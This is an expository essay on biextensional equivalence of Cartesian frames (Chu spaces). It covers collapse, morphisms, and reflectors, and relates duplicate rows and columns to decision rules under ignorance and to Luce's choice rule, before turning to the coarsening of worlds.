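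Ĉ is homotopy equivalent to C, and D̂ to D. If C and D are homotopy equivalent, then by transitivity Ĉ and D̂ are too, so by the lemma they are isomorphic. Conversely, if Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic, they are homotopy equivalent, so by transitivity C and D are too.

Garrabrant finds the definition with morphisms far more tedious to check for a given pair of tables than deleting duplicates, but it is more useful in general proofs, such as the proof that sums preserve equivalence. Garrabrant takes the morphisms between two equivalent frames C and C′ and extends them to C ⊕ D and C′ ⊕ D. Options from C and C′ map as before, options from D map to themselves, and a pair of environments (e, f) changes only in its first member. Composing the extended morphisms in either order still takes each option and environment to a duplicate of itself, so there is no need to work out the collapse of a sum.

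In several proofs about subagents, Garrabrant and colleagues choose morphisms that leave the options unchanged in both directions. Both round trips then return every option to itself, so they only need to check the two morphism equations.

### Morphisms in both directions are not enough

The definition requires more than a morphism in each direction. For example, let x be the world in which a person wins no lottery prize and y the world in which they win one. Let C have a single option and a single environment, leading to x, and let D be the following table, in which the person can enter the lottery.

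| D | her number loses | her number wins |
|---|---|---|
| **stay out** | x | x |
| **buy a ticket** | x | y |

One map from C to D sends C's option to "stay out" and both of D's environments to C's only environment. Staying out always gives x, so the equation holds. A map from D to C sends both of D's options to C's only option, and C's environment to "her number loses". Both options give x in that environment, so the equation holds again. The frames are still not equivalent, because neither has duplicates, they have different sizes, and y occurs only in D.

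The round trip that starts at D fails because it takes "buy a ticket" to C's only option and then back to "stay out". These two options are not duplicates, since they lead to different worlds when her number wins. The round trip from C sends everything back to itself. No other choice of morphisms would help, because "stay out" is the only row of D that contains nothing but x, and "her number loses" is the only such column. The proof of the lemma fails at the same point. We still have j(g(a)) = a, so g never merges two options, but g sends no option of C to "buy a ticket".

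The two steps of a morphism show why this can happen. To go from C to D, we copy C's column and then add a row. To go back, we drop the winning column, which makes the two rows duplicates, and then merge them. Each direction adds or removes something that matters, but the conditions on one morphism don't depend on the other.

If two frames have morphisms in both directions, their agents can ensure the same sets. In the lottery example, both agents can ensure exactly the sets that contain x. Such agents can still differ in what they can observe. In the example, C's agent can observe every set because it has only one option, while D's agent cannot observe {x} because the winning column contains both worlds.

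Equal ensurable sets don't guarantee a morphism either. In both the two-hand and three-cup coin games, the guesser can ensure only W, yet there is no morphism from the first game to the second. Each column of the three-cup table has "right" in a different row, so g would have to map two rows onto three.

### Is the collapse canonical?

Constructing Ĉ requires no arbitrary choices, so *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) describes the collapse of a Chu space as a "naturally defined" quotient. The collapse also acts on morphisms without arbitrary choices. Manzouri (2017) proves in *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category* that every morphism from C to D induces one from Ĉ to D̂, which sends the group of a to the group of g(a) and the group of f to the group of h(f). The collapse is therefore a functor, since it acts on both frames and morphisms and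 respects composition and identities.

The functor gives a shorter proof of half of the theorem above. Two morphisms from C to D induce the same morphism between collapses exactly when both send any given option to the same group, that is, when they are homotopic. If φ and ψ form a homotopy equivalence, their composites in both orders therefore induce the identity on Ĉ and on D̂. So Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic, and this proof doesn't use the axiom of choice.

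It's harder to find a canonical morphism between C and Ĉ. In the comments on *Biextensional Equivalence*, a reader asked whether the collapse has a universal property, since one of the morphism's two functions seems to go the wrong way in either direction. The answer was to think of the collapse as a reflector.

A family of frames is reflective if each frame C has a morphism r to some member R of the family, and every morphism from C to a member of the family is r followed by exactly one morphism from R. The reflector is the operation that takes C to R. If the collapse were a reflector onto the biextensional frames, there would be a distinguished morphism from C to Ĉ, and every morphism from C to a biextensional frame would pass through it. A follow-up comment objected that any function choosing one environment from each group could serve as the backward half of the morphism from C to Ĉ,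 and that there seemed to be no natural way to choose among these functions.

A very small table confirms the objection. Let C have one option and two environments, drizzle and downpour, both leading to the world x in which it rains:

| C | drizzle | downpour |
|---|---|---|
| **wait** | x | x |

The collapse Ĉ of C has one row and one column, which we call rain. There are two morphisms from C to Ĉ: r₁, which translates rain into drizzle, and r₂, which translates rain into downpour. If we choose r₁ as the distinguished morphism, then r₂ would have to be r₁ followed by some morphism from Ĉ to itself. The only such morphism is the identity, and r₁ followed by the identity is r₁, so it cannot equal r₂. The same argument applies if we choose r₂ instead.

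The two morphisms differ only in the backward half. According to *Bifinite Chu Spaces* (2009), the forward half determines the backward half when the source has no duplicate columns. The problem therefore comes entirely from the choice between duplicate environments.

No other biextensional frame R can replace Ĉ here. If R had the required property, the two morphisms from C to Ĉ would have to come from two different morphisms from R to Ĉ. A morphism from R to Ĉ picks out a column of R that contains only x. R has no duplicate columns, so it has at most one such column, and there is at most one morphism from R to Ĉ. The biextensional frames are therefore not reflective.

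A reply in the exchange suggested that the objection might be right, but that the collapse still met Wikipedia's definition, which requires r to exist but not to be unique. That doesn't help with this table, because whichever of the two morphisms we choose, the other doesn't pass through it. But the first answer was correct if we count homotopic morphisms as one. Then r₁ and r₂, which are homotopic, are the same morphism, every frame is isomorphic to its collapse, and the collapse is a reflector.

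### Merging rows and columns separately

The commenter who raised the objection also proposed merging the rows and the columns separately, a repair that works with ordinary morphisms. Write (Â, E) for the table C with its duplicate rows merged and its columns left alone. A morphism from C to (Â, E) sends each option to its group and leaves each environment unchanged. Now suppose (g, h) is any morphism from C to a frame D without duplicate rows. Since g preserves duplicates and D has none, g sends all members of a group to the same option of D. So g factors uniquely through the map from options to groups, and h stays the same. Merging rows is therefore a reflector onto the frames without duplicate rows.

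Merging columns is canonical in the opposite direction. Let (A, Ê) be C with only its duplicate columns merged. A function from E to Ê sends each environment to its group. The environment half of a morphism runs backward, so this function belongs to a morphism from (A, Ê) to C. Every morphism into C from a frame without duplicate columns factors through this one in exactly one way. Category theorists therefore call the family of frames without duplicate columns coreflective.

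Merging the rows of C gives a morphism out of C, and merging the columns of (Â, E) gives a morphism into (Â, E) from Ĉ. Together they form the zigzag

C → (Â, E) ← Ĉ.

Neither arrow requires a choice. The drizzle table has no duplicate rows, so (Â, E) is C itself and the first arrow is the identity. The second arrow, which maps both drizzle and downpour to rain, is the only morphism from Ĉ to C. Both arrows point to (Â, E), so they connect C to Ĉ without forming a single morphism.

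Manzouri lists the pair of merging functions as a morphism from a Chu space to its collapse. But the definition of a morphism requires the backward function to map groups of columns to columns, and the merging function maps columns to groups. This doesn't affect the functor, which only relates one collapse to another.

In *Big Toy Models*, Samson Abramsky avoids the problem by starting with extensional Chu spaces, which have no duplicate columns. He proves that the inclusion of the biextensional spaces into the extensional ones has a left adjoint, so for an extensional C and a biextensional D, the morphisms from C to D correspond one to one with those from Ĉ to D. Forming Ĉ from C only merges duplicate rows, so the morphism from C to Ĉ can leave every column in place.

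Abramsky applies this to quantum mechanics. His rows are nonzero vectors representing states of a physical system, his columns are yes-or-no questions about it, and each entry is the probability that the answer is yes. No two questions are duplicates, but two vectors are duplicates exactly when one is a multiple of the other. The collapse therefore has one row for each ray, which is a vector and all its multiples. Physicists already use rays as pure states.

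When Chu spaces are built from objects other than sets, one must first define what counts as merging. *Nucleus I* (2020) does this with a factorisation system, which splits each map into a part that merges elements and a part that keeps them distinct. *On Monadic Vector-Valued Integration* (2024) gives the general result, with a left adjoint for merging rows and a right adjoint for merging columns. Barr's *The Separated Extensional Chu Category* treats the spaces with no duplicate rows or columns as the intersection of a reflective family and its coreflective dual. The drizzle table shows that such an intersection need not be reflective.

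## What the test ignores, and when ignored duplicates change a decision

A frame leaves out how hard an option is, why the agent takes it and the process by which the agent carries it out, unless the worlds record these things. Suppose a woman has a friend in hospital. She can walk there, take the bus or stay at home, and if she goes, it may be out of affection or because her mother told her to. If W contains only "friend visited" and "friend not visited", every way of visiting gives the same row, and deleting duplicates leaves two options. Walking for an hour then counts as the same option as taking a short bus ride, and so do visiting out of affection and visiting out of obedience. Likewise, adding up a bill in one's head and using a calculator are one option if W records only the total and both methods always get it right.

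Garrabrant and colleagues defend the merger by saying that two rows whose outcomes never differ are a single act from the agent's point of view. They think equivalence removes inessential details and leaves the structure that matters for decisions. This raises the philosophical question of whether options can differ in ways their outcomes don't capture, and the mathematical question of whether deleting duplicates can change what a decision rule recommends.

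The woman might reply that the walk and the bus ride are different to her. Garrabrant's answer in *Biextensional Equivalence* is to record such differences in the worlds, which can include facts about the agent as well as its surroundings. If her tired legs matter, "visited, tired" and "visited, rested" should be different worlds. Effort and motive can therefore matter under the test, but anyone who thinks they do has to describe them as differences in what happens.

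Garrabrant puts more weight on the worlds than on the options because a list of options belongs to one division into agent and environment, and he doesn't treat any such division as the true one. Frames that divide the same situation differently can all share the same worlds.

### The choice of worlds settles the answer

One objection is that this only replaces one question with another. Whether walking and riding are the same option now depends on whether "visited on foot" and "visited by bus" are the same world, which the test does not determine.

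In any frame with at least one environment, the test can count any two options as the same or as different, depending on the choice of W. Suppose we sort the options into groups, in any way, and replace each world a·e with the pair (a·e, the group that a belongs to). Two options are now duplicates exactly when they were duplicates before and belong to the same group. If every option has its own group, no duplicates remain. If W instead has only one world, all options are duplicates.

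One defense of the test is that we can always refine W by adding to the worlds any difference that the test ignores. The construction with pairs guarantees that this works, but refining W also changes what the agent controls and observes.

Suppose we record the woman's motive in W, with "visit out of affection" and "visit out of obedience" as separate options. The set of worlds in which she acts out of affection contains every world in the first row and none in the second, so she controls her motive. Many people would say that she can choose to visit but can't choose to do it out of affection. We could avoid this result by making her affection part of the environment, but then it no longer distinguishes two of her options. If some options have a feature and others lack it, recording that feature in W always makes it controllable.

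The effect on observation is worse. In C₂, the table for the person who looks out of the window, the options u ("always take the umbrella") and u↔r ("take it only if it rains") both lead to ur when it rains, though one is a habit and the other a response to the weather. If we record the policy in the world, ur splits into "ur by policy u" and "ur by policy u↔r". To observe rain, she needs an option that gives the same result as u when it rains and as n when it doesn't. That option would have to produce "ur by policy u" in the rain column and "ns by policy n" in the sun column, which is impossible because every world in a row now records the same policy. She therefore can't observe rain, although she still looks out of the window and acts on what she sees.

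This happens to every agent with at least two options and at least one environment once W records which option the agent took. Let S be observable, and let a₀ and a₁ be different options. The option that copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it has only one label, so its row lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Every column also lies entirely on one side of an observable set, and the row meets every column, so all the columns are on the same side as the row. The agent can therefore observe only sets that contain every world in its table or none of them.

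So W has to leave out some of the inner workings of options for observation to be a meaningful concept. If W contained complete physical histories of the universe, the most detailed choice, all physically different options would stay distinct, and deleting duplicates would remove almost nothing.

One might look for a principle for deciding which differences belong in W. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) discusses John Broome's proposal that two outcomes are distinct exactly when it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's own variant counts them as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, so it also separates outcomes that a rational person must regard as incomparable. On either principle, the walk and the bus ride have different outcomes as long as it is rational to mind an hour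 on foot. But a rational person may mind many things, so W could become very large. Both principles also make W depend on a theory of rational preference, while Garrabrant deliberately leaves preferences out of the definition of a frame.

### Duplicate environments

For the rest of the argument, let W be fixed, with utilities as worlds. Someone is planning a party and can hold it outdoors (a) or indoors (b):

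| | dry | rain |
|---|---|---|
| **a: outdoors** | 10 | 0 |
| **b: indoors** | 4 | 4 |

She has no idea how likely rain is. Economists call this a decision under ignorance and have proposed several rules for it. The equal-weights rule, also called the Laplace rule or the principle of insufficient reason, gives every column the same probability and picks the option with the highest average. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best option in each column, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

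Now she splits rain into drizzle and downpour. Neither option distinguishes them, so a becomes (10, 0, 0) and b becomes (4, 4, 4). The two tables are biextensionally equivalent, but the rules don't all treat them alike:

| Rule | Two columns | Three columns | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (average) | a 5, b 4 | a 3.33, b 4 | a, then b |
| Maximin (worst case) | a 0, b 4 | a 0, b 4 | b both times |
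| Minimax regret (largest regret) | a 4, b 6 | a 4, b 6 | a both times |

When every column has equal weight, splitting rain into several identical columns gives rain more total weight, which changes the decision to holding the party indoors. The other two rules are unaffected because repeating a column never changes a minimum or a maximum.

The requirement that repeated columns make no difference predates Cartesian frames by about seventy years. John Milnor called it column duplication in *Games Against Nature*, a study of rules for decisions under ignorance that appeared as a RAND memorandum, Milnor (1951), and in print in 1954. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, wanted a criterion that doesn't presuppose a fixed list of states of nature, which are the columns here. They required that deleting repeated states not change which options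 are optimal. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other. If someone knows nothing about the weather, dividing rain into two kinds shouldn't make her treat rain as more likely.

But the condition conflicts with others that also look reasonable, such as column linearity, which says that adding the same amount to every entry of one column should not change the choice. If the party-giver's uncle promises her a present worth 5 whenever it rains, wherever she holds the party, the present gives her no reason to prefer one place to the other. Yet the options become (10, 5) and (4, 9), with worst cases of 5 and 4, so maximin switches from b to a.

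The conflict is general. According to a theorem of Milnor's that Maskin restates, equal weights is the only rule that satisfies column linearity together with three other requirements:

- the labels of states and options don't matter;
- the rule never picks an option that another option beats in every state;
- adding or removing options doesn't change how the rule ranks the rest.

The equal-weights rule violates column duplication, so no rule can satisfy all five conditions. Minimax regret satisfies column linearity and column duplication, but adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones.

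### The price of ignoring duplicate environments

Arrow and Hurwicz also proved that a rule unaffected by repeated states can take only an option's best and worst outcomes into account, provided it meets a few mild conditions. The proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) is short enough to follow with numbers. Suppose there are three states, and compare the options

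x = (0, 0, 10) and y = (10, 10, 0).

Neither x = (0, 0, 10) nor y = (10, 10, 0) distinguishes the first two states, so we can merge them, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in which state gets which payoff, so someone who is completely ignorant about the states should be indifferent between them, and therefore between x and y. For the same reason, she should be indifferent between y and its reordering (0, 10, 10). By transitivity, (0, 0, 10) is exactly as good as (0, 10, 10). Any option (0, k, 10) with k between 0 and 10 is at least as good as the first and no better than the second, so the middle payoff doesn't affect its rank.

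With a thousand states, the same argument implies that an option that gives 10 in 999 states and 0 in one is exactly as good as one that gives 10 in one state and 0 in 999. This is hard to accept. Even with three states, (0, 10, 10) is never worse than (0, 0, 10) and is sometimes better, so most people would say a rational agent must prefer it.

Gustafsson turns this into an impossibility theorem. No rule can satisfy all of the following:

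- **Invariance:** splitting a state into two duplicates doesn't change the ranking.
- **Symmetry:** if the only two available options differ just by swapping the payoffs of two states, neither of which is more probable than the other, they are equally good.
- **Strong dominance:** an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some state is better.
- **Expansion consistency:** adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others.
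- **Transitivity:** if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Gustafsson would give up invariance. The usual objection to equal weights is that they depend on an arbitrary division into states, but he rejects this objection because it would rule out every plausible rule. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this dependence, but both violate strong dominance. Someone who cares more about invariance than about strong dominance could keep invariance and give up strong dominance instead. The theorem doesn't establish which choice is right, but it shows that treating duplicate environments as inessential is a substantive commitment for an agent without probabilities.

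It may seem that we can rescue equal weights by always deleting duplicate columns before taking the average. In the party example this gives a 5 and b 4 however finely we divide the rain. But suppose the party-giver now thinks of a third option, a walk in the rain, which is worth 3 in a drizzle and nothing otherwise:

| | dry | drizzle | downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a: outdoors** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
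| **b: indoors** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **c: walk** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Drizzle and downpour are no longer duplicates, so all three columns stay. The averages are 3.33 for a, 4 for b and 1 for c, and the rule now recommends b. Thinking of an option she would never take has changed her choice between a and b, which violates expansion consistency.

To avoid this difficulty, Gustafsson suggests counting two states as different if any *possible* option, available or not, has different outcomes in them. The list of states then no longer depends on the available options. As he admits, it would probably also become enormous, because for almost any way of splitting a state, some conceivable act (such as a bet on the split) has an outcome that depends on it. Biextensional collapse compares columns only on the options in the table, so the states it distinguishes still depend on those options.

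### Putting probabilities on the columns

Equal weighting causes trouble because it treats the number of columns as information about probability. A frame doesn't contain probabilities, so the natural fix is to state them explicitly and add them up when columns merge.

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a finite frame, let μ(e) be the probability of environment e, and let u(w) be the utility of world w. The expected utility of an option a is the sum of μ(e)·u(a·e) over all environments e. When we merge duplicate columns, let each group ê have the probability

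μ̂(ê) = the sum of μ(e′) over all e′ in ê.

All the environments in a group give the same world for option a, so we can add their probabilities first and then multiply the sum by that world's utility. Every option therefore keeps its expected utility.

If the party-giver assigns dry weather, drizzle and downpour a probability of 1/3 each, then a is worth 3.33 and b is worth 4. Merging drizzle and downpour gives rain a probability of 2/3 and leaves both values unchanged. If she assigns dry weather a probability of 1/2, then a is worth 5 whether rain has one column or two. Her choice now depends on how likely she thinks rain is, and no longer on how many columns it has.

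With this addition, two tables with the same collapse are equivalent only if their merged columns also have the same probabilities. The party table with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 is the same frame as the party table with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but a different decision problem.

The version of the test that uses morphisms needs more care. Given a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a probability for each environment f of D, we can give each environment e of C the total probability of the environments that h sends to e. Each option a then has the same expected utility in C as g(a) has in D, because a·h(f) and g(a)⋆f are the same world. But a morphism from the three-column party table to its collapse must send rain to either drizzle or downpour, so one of them gets the whole probability of rain and the other gets zero. If both originally had positive probability, no morphism in this direction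 reproduces the original probabilities. It is simpler to define equivalence through the collapse and add up the probabilities of duplicate environments.

The repair also assumes that one set of probabilities applies to every row, which is false in some treatments of Newcomb's problem, the example Garrabrant and colleagues use to introduce decision tables. In this problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a second, smaller prize. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it predicted that she would take the box alone. Some decision theorists say that the probability of finding the money depends on what she chooses. Suppose she can take the box alone either immediately or after long hesitation, and the predictor tends to mistake hesitant people for people who will take both. If W records only the money, the two options have identical rows, but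 on this view the immediate choice has the higher expected payoff, so merging the rows would hide a difference that matters. Adding probabilities therefore makes it safe to merge duplicate columns, but merging duplicate rows is safe only if they also have the same probabilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't work any of this out. They leave adding a probability measure over environments to future work, which would let the framework express that an agent maximises expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts Cartesian frames as its basic model of agents. It also describes AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. That prior is part of AIXI rather than of the frames, which the paper introduces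 in the original way, as Chu spaces made up of an agent and an environment.

### Duplicate options

Duplicate rows do not affect a rule that picks the best option, because a copy of the best option ties with it and either choice gives the same result. Copies matter for rules that give every option some chance of being chosen. Economists use such rules to describe people, who often choose differently when they face the same options again.

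The best known is the rule that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option s has a positive value v(s), and the probability of choosing s from a set of options is

v(s) ÷ (the sum of the values of all options in the set).

The ratio of the probability of choosing s to that of choosing t is then v(s)/v(t), whatever other options are available. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, from a textbook chapter on discrete choice, explains that the multinomial logit model, which transport researchers use to predict how people travel, has the same property.

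Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's rule goes wrong when some of the options are nearly the same. Blavatskyy (2023) describes the version that became famous, in which a traveller can take a car or a blue bus and chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical to the blue one except for its colour. If all three options have the same value, Luce's rule gives each a probability of 1/3, so the chance of taking a bus rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and with nine such buses it would be 9/10. One would instead expect the traveller to go on taking the car half the time and to divide the other half between the buses.

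If the worlds in a frame don't record the colour of the bus, the two buses have identical rows, so the table with one bus is equivalent to the table with two. Luce's rule makes different predictions for the two tables, so the claim that duplicate options are inessential is false for this rule.

We can merge duplicate environments by adding their probabilities, but adding Luce values doesn't work for duplicate actions. Drizzle and downpour are two ways for it to rain, so the probability of rain is the sum of theirs. If we added the Luce values of the two buses, the merged bus would have a value of 2 against the car's 1, and the chance of taking a bus would still be 2/3. To get the expected answer of 1/2, we have to keep the value of one bus and drop the other. Frames treat rows and columns symmetrically, but the numbers we attach to them don't always combine in the same way.

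Applying Luce's rule only after deleting duplicates gives 1/2 for the bus. But if we add a very unlikely environment in which the drivers of the red buses are on strike, the two bus rows differ in one column, so both stay in the table. If the values of the three options are still nearly equal, the chance of taking a bus rises to about 2/3, which is too large a change for an event that almost never happens.

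Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, propose a different repair, the attribute rule. In the rule's simplest form, the chooser first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks at random among the options that have it. In their example, "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, so the chooser picks a single bus over the train with probability 0.6. If there are three buses, each has probability 0.2, and the train still has 0.4.

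Unlike Garrabrant, Gul and colleagues call two buses duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options. Whether the buses are duplicates therefore depends on the person's choices, not on the buses themselves. If a traveller cares about colour, the red and blue buses aren't duplicates for her, however similar they are mechanically. This suggests choosing W empirically, by including colour exactly when her choices respond to it. But that requires a large record of choices from many different sets of options, and a frame contains no record of what the agent actually does.

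The attribute rule also handles options that overlap without being duplicates. In another of their examples, a large airline flies to two destinations, and two small airlines fly to one each. A traveller likes both destinations equally and doesn't care which airline she flies. When only the large airline and one small one are available, half her trips are to the destination that only the large airline serves. She splits the other half equally between the two airlines, so the large one gets 3/4 of her trips. When all three are available, the large airline shares both destinations and gets 1/2. To fit the 3/4, the Luce values would have to be 3 for the large airline and 1 for each small one, which predicts 3/5 when all three are available. Deleting duplicates doesn't correct this prediction, because biextensional collapse compares rows one pair at a time, and the small airlines duplicate the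 large one only when taken together.

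## Coarsening the worlds, and when different frames become the same

Biextensional equivalence holds W fixed, so it can't be used to compare a table that records the colour of a bus with one that leaves it out. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* criticises older models of agency partly because they don't let the modeller switch between levels of description. Frames allow this through a function on worlds.

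### Replacing each world by a less detailed one

Let p be a function from a set of worlds W to a set of worlds V. If C = (A, E, ·) is a frame over W, then p°(C) is the frame over V with the same options and environments, but with each world w in the table replaced by p(w). The cell for option a and environment e therefore contains p(a·e). If p is surjective, meaning that every member of V is p(w) for some w in W, then V is a coarse version of W, and W is a refined version of V.

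Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining W as a plane whose points are worlds, then dividing the plane into neighbourhoods and treating each one as a single new world. A proposition is true at a new world if it is true everywhere in that neighbourhood, false if it is false everywhere, and undetermined otherwise. For example, suppose V, the set of new worlds, has one world in which Amy eats a sandwich for lunch and another in which she eats spaghetti. The sandwich world includes points where her socks are red and points where they are yellow, so V doesn't specify their colour.

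Whether two tables match depends only on how the neighbourhoods partition W, not on what we name them, as long as we use the same names in both tables. We can call this partition the grain of the description.

Coarsening by itself keeps all the rows and columns, but it can turn some of them into duplicates. We therefore usually collapse the table again afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with someone who may ask for chocolate. The environment determines which snacks are available:

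| D | oranges only | apples only | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

D has no duplicate rows or columns. Now let p replace each snack with how much this person enjoys it, which is 2 for an apple or an orange and 3 for chocolate:

| p°(D) | oranges only | apples only | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
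|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns are now identical, and so are the last two. Merging them leaves a table with two columns:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

The environment no longer includes the kind of fruit, even though we changed only the worlds. How much detail is lost depends on the person's tastes. If she liked oranges less, at 1, all four columns would stay distinct. If she liked all three snacks equally, the whole table would shrink to a single cell, and asking for chocolate would be the same option as not asking.

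### The walker, the colours and the bears

Garrabrant's walker, who thinks of green or red and either stays home or goes out, has a table with eight different worlds when W includes her thoughts. Writing g or r for the colour, h or w for home or walk, and s or b for safe or bears, it looks like this:

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | ghs | ghb |
| **green, walk** | gws | gwb |
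| **red, home** | rhs | rhb |
| **red, walk** | rws | rwb |

Garrabrant showed this table next to the one without thoughts, and a reader asked whether the two were equivalent. They are not, because they have no world in common, but the reader was told that Garrabrant would later explain an important relationship between them. He did so in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), the fifth post of the series.

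The relationship is coarsening. Let p delete the first letter of each world, so that ghs and rhs both become hs. The first and third rows then both become (hs, hb), and the second and fourth both become (ws, wb). The result is exactly the table without thoughts.

A coarsening can drop a feature in only some of the worlds. Garrabrant also considers someone who cares about bears only if the walker goes out and might meet them. Then ghs and ghb become a single world gh, rhs and rhb become rh, and the four walking worlds stay as they are. The rows are now (gh, gh), (gws, gwb), (rh, rh) and (rws, rwb). W has shrunk from eight worlds to six, but no two rows or columns are identical, so there is nothing to collapse. Neither this coarsening nor the one without thoughts refines the other, because each keeps a distinction that the other drops. Dropping both distinctions leaves three worlds: home, a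 safe walk and a walk with bears.

### Equivalent frames stay equivalent

Coarsening never separates two frames that were already equivalent. That is, if C ≃ D, then p°(C) ≃ p°(D) for every function p.

To prove this, first note that two rows of C that agree in every column still agree after we apply p, because p sends equal worlds to equal worlds. The same is true of columns. If we merge the duplicates in C before coarsening, we therefore only merge rows and columns that would be duplicates afterwards anyway. So p°(C) ≃ p°(Ĉ), and for the same reason p°(D) ≃ p°(D̂). Since C and D are equivalent, some way of reordering rows and columns turns Ĉ into D̂, and the same reordering turns p°(Ĉ) into p°(D̂). Putting these together,

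p°(C) ≃ p°(Ĉ) ≅ p°(D̂) ≃ p°(D).

*Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves the result with morphisms instead. The two morphisms between C and D are still morphisms after coarsening, and composing them in either order still takes each option to itself or a duplicate of it.

The converse is false. C₁, in which the person decides on her umbrella without knowing the weather, is not equivalent to G, in which the weather reacts to her umbrella. But they become equivalent if we keep only the umbrella, replacing ur and us with u, and nr and ns with n. Both tables then have one row full of u and one row full of n, and both collapse to a single column. The two frames differed in whether it would have rained anyway had she chosen otherwise, and that difference is lost when the worlds no longer include the weather.

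Coarsening two frames and then taking their sum gives the same result as taking the sum and then coarsening it. The same is true of products and duals. Someone who wants a less detailed description of a large composite agent can therefore coarsen its parts, which may be much smaller, before combining them.

### Coarsening adds morphisms

Every morphism from C to D is also a morphism from p°(C) to p°(D), with the same two functions. Different morphisms therefore stay different, which is what it means for p° to be faithful. p° is full if it also adds no new morphisms between any two frames. This holds whenever p is injective, meaning that it never sends two worlds to the same one, because the only condition on a morphism is that certain worlds are equal, and an injective p creates no new equalities. Abramsky proves both results in *Big Toy Models*.

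An injective p can rename the worlds or include them in a larger set. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* uses such an inclusion to define 1_S, the bystander who knows that the world will be in S. It starts with a bystander whose set of worlds is S, then includes S in W. The table stays the same, but some worlds in W never appear in it.

If p merges two different worlds, the functor it induces on frames is not full, meaning that coarsening adds a morphism between some pair of frames. To see this, suppose p(w) = p(w′) for different worlds w and w′. Take one frame with a single option and a single environment leading to w, and another like it leading to w′. There is only one possible pair of functions from the first frame to the second, and it is not a morphism because w and w′ are different. After coarsening, both frames lead to the same world, so the pair is a morphism.

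New morphisms don't always make frames equivalent. With all four umbrella worlds, there is no morphism from C₁ to G. Each world occurs once in each table, so a morphism would have to match u with u and n with n. It would then also have to match a column containing ur and nr with one containing ur and ns. But if the worlds record only the weather, C₁ has two identical rows, and G doesn't:

| C₁, weather only | r | s |
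|---|---|---|
| **u** | r | s |
| **n** | r | s |

| G, weather only | rain follows the umbrella | rain avoids the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | r | s |
| **n** | s | r |

Now the frames are comparable, because there is a morphism from C₁ to G. It sends both of her options to u, translates "rain follows the umbrella" into rain, and translates "rain avoids the umbrella" into sun. But the frames are still not the same. There is no morphism from G to C₁, because C₁'s rain column has r in every row and every column of G contains an s.

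### The grains at which two frames agree

Suppose C and D become equivalent under p, and we then coarsen V further with a function q from V to U. Applying p and then q to each cell is the same as applying the combined function, so the theorem gives

(q∘p)°(C) = q°(p°(C)) ≃ q°(p°(D)) = (q∘p)°(D).

If two frames agree at one grain, they agree at every coarser one.

At the coarsest grain there is only one world. Every frame with at least one option and at least one environment then has the same entry in all its cells, so it collapses to a single row and a single column. All such frames are therefore equivalent at this grain, including a chess player's and a stone's. Frames without options or without environments are an exception, because coarsening can't create a row or a column. So 0, ⊤ and null remain inequivalent to one another and to every frame with a non-empty table, whatever the grain.

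For any two non-empty frames there is therefore always some grain at which they agree. One might hope for a single finest one, which would measure how similar they are, but there need not be one. Suppose a bowl of fruit offers four possible worlds:

- a: a red apple;
- b: a green pear;
- c: a red pear;
- d: a green apple.

Ann can choose between a and b, and Ben between c and d. Nothing else affects the outcome, so each has a table with two rows and one column. If we record only the colour, a and c merge, as do b and d. Ann and Ben can then each choose between red and green, so their frames are equivalent. If we record only the kind of fruit, a and d merge, as do b and c. Both can then choose between an apple and a pear, so the frames are again equivalent. But the coarsest grain that keeps both colour and kind separates all four worlds, so Ann and Ben have no outcome in common.

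So Ann and Ben can have the same choice under each of two descriptions and still differ when we combine the descriptions. Of the fifteen ways to partition the four worlds, the frames coincide under exactly three: colour alone, kind alone, and the single world that records neither. Under any other partition, at least one frame has an outcome that the other can't reach.

C₁ and G have four worlds too, and the pattern is richer. Each entry below gives the rows of a table, separated by a slash:

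| What the worlds record | C₁ | G | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella and weather | ur, us / nr, ns | ur, us / ns, nr | no |
| umbrella, and weather only if she has none | u, u / nr, ns | u, u / ns, nr | yes |
| umbrella, and weather only if she has one | ur, us / n, n | ur, us / n, n | yes |
| umbrella only | u, u / n, n | u, u / n, n | yes |
| weather only | r, s / r, s | r, s / s, r | no |
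| whether the umbrella matches the weather | yes, no / no, yes | yes, no / yes, no | no |
| whether she gets wet | dry, dry / wet, dry | dry, dry / dry, wet | yes |

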